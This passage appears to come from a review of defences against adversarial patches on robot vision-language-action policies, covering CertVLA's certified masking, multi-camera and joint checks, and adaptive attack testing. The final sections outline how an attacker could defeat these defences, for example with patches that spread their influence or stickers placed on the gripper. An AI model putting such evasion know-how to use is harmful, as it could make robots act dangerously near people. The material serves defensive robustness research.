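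This proof relies on two labels being either the same or different. A robot's actions are continuous, so masking a corner of the table might change a movement from 2.0 to 2.1 cm, and the outputs almost never agree exactly. The defence therefore needs a tolerance, and an attacker can exploit any error within it. These errors may add up over a rollout.

A proof about a single image doesn't cover the images that follow, so the defence has to hold at every decision, on scenes the robot reaches while under attack. Even if each image had an independent 99% chance of passing, all 30 decisions in a rollout would pass only 74% of the time.

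Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CertVLA*, adapted the masking idea to robot actions. (They are not the team that attacked cameras with lasers.) They first record how much each pair of masks changes the actions in clean rollouts. This gives a normal variation $Q_{ij}$ for every pair. During a task, the method applies a first mask $i$, computes the action $A_i$, and then adds each possible second mask $j$ to get $A_{ij}$. It accepts $A_i$ if

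$$d(A_{ij},A_i)\le \tau\,Q_{ij}\quad\text{for every } j$$

where $d$ measures the difference between two action chunks and $\tau$ is a tolerance. (A tiny constant that prevents division by zero is left out.) One of the second masks must cover the patch, so at least one $A_{ij}$ is free of the attacker's influence, and the accepted action lies close to it.

Suppose the tolerance is 0.3 cm and the first mask misses the patch, which makes the policy move 5 cm. Adding a second mask that covers the patch changes the movement to 2.1 cm. The 2.9 cm difference exceeds the tolerance, so the method rejects this first mask and tries another. With a first mask that covers the patch, the policy might move 2.0 cm, and adding second masks might give 1.8 to 2.2 cm. These are all within 0.3 cm of 2.0 cm, so the method accepts 2.0 cm.

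A rollout is certified only if every decision passes. The certificate guarantees that each executed action chunk was close to one computed without the patch, but not that the task succeeds. To guarantee success, Lu and colleagues must also assume that staying within the tolerance throughout a rollout is always enough to finish the task. They state this assumption openly, and checking it for every possible rollout would be impractical.

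The table gives success rates in LIBERO under attack, averaged over the four suites. "Certified" counts only successes in which every decision passed.

| Policy | Patch, defended | Patch, certified | Texture, defended | Texture, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, retrained on masked images | 94.0% | 82.5% | 70.3% | 56.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0% | 94.0% | 78.0% | 76.8% |
| π0 | 83.5% | 61.8% | 84.0% | 62.5% |
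| π0.5 | 90.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% | 88.5% |

These rates are high, but without undefended results for comparison, the size of the gain is unclear. After retraining on masked images, OpenVLA reached 94%, which is higher than the original model achieved without any attack in Xu and colleagues' experiments, so the retraining must have changed the policy itself.

The tolerance is also hard to interpret. Lu and colleagues chose it so that at least half of clean rollouts should pass, and only about half should pass if they are similar to the calibration rollouts. Yet OpenVLA-OFT received a certificate in 94% of attacked rollouts. The calibration rollouts probably varied more than the test rollouts, which would make the tolerance looser than necessary. The certificate is valid for any tolerance, but a looser one gives a weaker guarantee.

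On a real arm, π0.5 succeeded in 9 of 10 trials without a patch, 4 of 10 with one, and 6 of 10 with both the patch and the defence. Only three trials received a certificate. The two extra successes with the defence could easily be due to chance.

The guarantee also holds only up to a certain patch size. Masks with side $M$ that move in steps of $s$ pixels cover patches up to $M-s+1$ pixels wide. For a single 224 × 224 image, 25 masks, each 75 pixels wide and moved in steps of 38 pixels, cover patches up to 38 pixels wide. Covering the 50-pixel patches that many attacks use requires steps of 26 pixels, which increases the number of masks to 49. Each decision then takes 50 to 2,450 policy runs, although many of them can run in parallel.

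A wrist camera makes the size limit harder to meet, because a 10 cm patch seen face-on from 25 cm away is 78 pixels wide, which is wider than the mask. Lu and colleagues found that larger masks, which hide more of the task, lowered both the defended and the certified success rates.

### Cameras, joint readings and limits on movement

A second camera helps when the attacker can disturb only one view, as the tablecloth experiments on π0.5 showed. But this protection is unreliable, because the digital patch in *PASA-KV* defeated a policy whose wrist view was clean.

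Joint readings give the arm's position, so they can be used to detect a false image of an arm. They can't show that the policy chose the wrong movement, because the arm is then exactly where the policy sent it. RECLAIM uses the readings only to interpret the image. Without that step, its success against UADA fell from 52.9% to 50.4%, a difference that could be due to chance over 240 rollouts. On the Goal suite, success fell by 12 points.

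None of these defence papers tests whether limiting a robot's speed or force stops a patch. Such limits should reduce the damage when an arm hits something, but many attacked robots stay within them. A robot that freezes, closes its gripper too early or picks up a knife instead of a carrot may never exceed either limit. The card-taking arm that Jia and colleagues attacked waited for a steady target before closing its gripper, but a printed patch still made it close on the person's hand in some attempts.

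An owner can also put helpful textures on objects in the workspace. The optimisation that makes adversarial textures can produce these if the loss rewards the correct output instead of a wrong one. A tray or tool with such a texture would be easier for a vision system to recognise in poor light or from an odd angle, but a hostile patch elsewhere in the image could still mislead the policy.

### Testing a defence against someone who knows it

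An adaptive attack is designed against the defended system. The tester gives the attacker the retrained weights and the rules of any filter, and the attacker optimises a new patch against the whole system. If a filter chooses between edits in a way that has no useful gradient, the attacker can replace that step with a smooth approximation or search for a patch by trial and error. If the defence is random, the attacker optimises the patch's average effect over the randomness.

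Old patches are a poor test of a defence, as the four-pixel policy shows. Its weights on the left side of the table are (4, −3, 1, −2), so the patch (1, 0, 1, 0) moves the gripper 4 + 1 = 5 cm. If retraining on that patch changes the third weight from 1 to −4, the same patch moves the gripper 4 − 4 = 0 cm and the defence looks perfect. But an attacker who knows the new weights can turn on only the first pixel and move the gripper 4 cm, enough to hit the glass 1.5 cm away.

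Among the retraining methods, Xu and colleagues come closest to testing against an attacker who adapts to the defence, because their training keeps producing new patches. They do not say whether they made new patches against the finished encoder. They tried two attacks that the training had not used, and the retrained policy had a lower success rate under one of these, UADA, than under EDPA. Liu and colleagues do not say whether they repeated their search on the retrained π0.5. Their original search found bad scenes in small regions of the possible range, so the policy may have learned to handle those regions while still failing in others. The data-collection experiments by Rasouli and colleagues and by Majumdar and colleagues did not include an attacker.

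Zhu and colleagues generated all their patches in advance, so RECLAIM has not been tested against an attacker who knows its rules either. Such an attacker could try to spread the patch's influence so that no region stands out. They could also put a sticker on the gripper, where the method discounts attention. A cell of the attention map that the arm covers completely keeps only about 37% of its score.

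CertVLA is the only one of these defences claimed to hold against an adaptive attacker, and the claim rests on a proof. The proof applies only to certified rollouts and to patches within the size limit, and it does not stop an attacker from pushing every action towards the edge of the tolerance. The success rates were measured with existing attack methods, so a patch designed to defeat CertVLA might leave fewer rollouts successful or certified.
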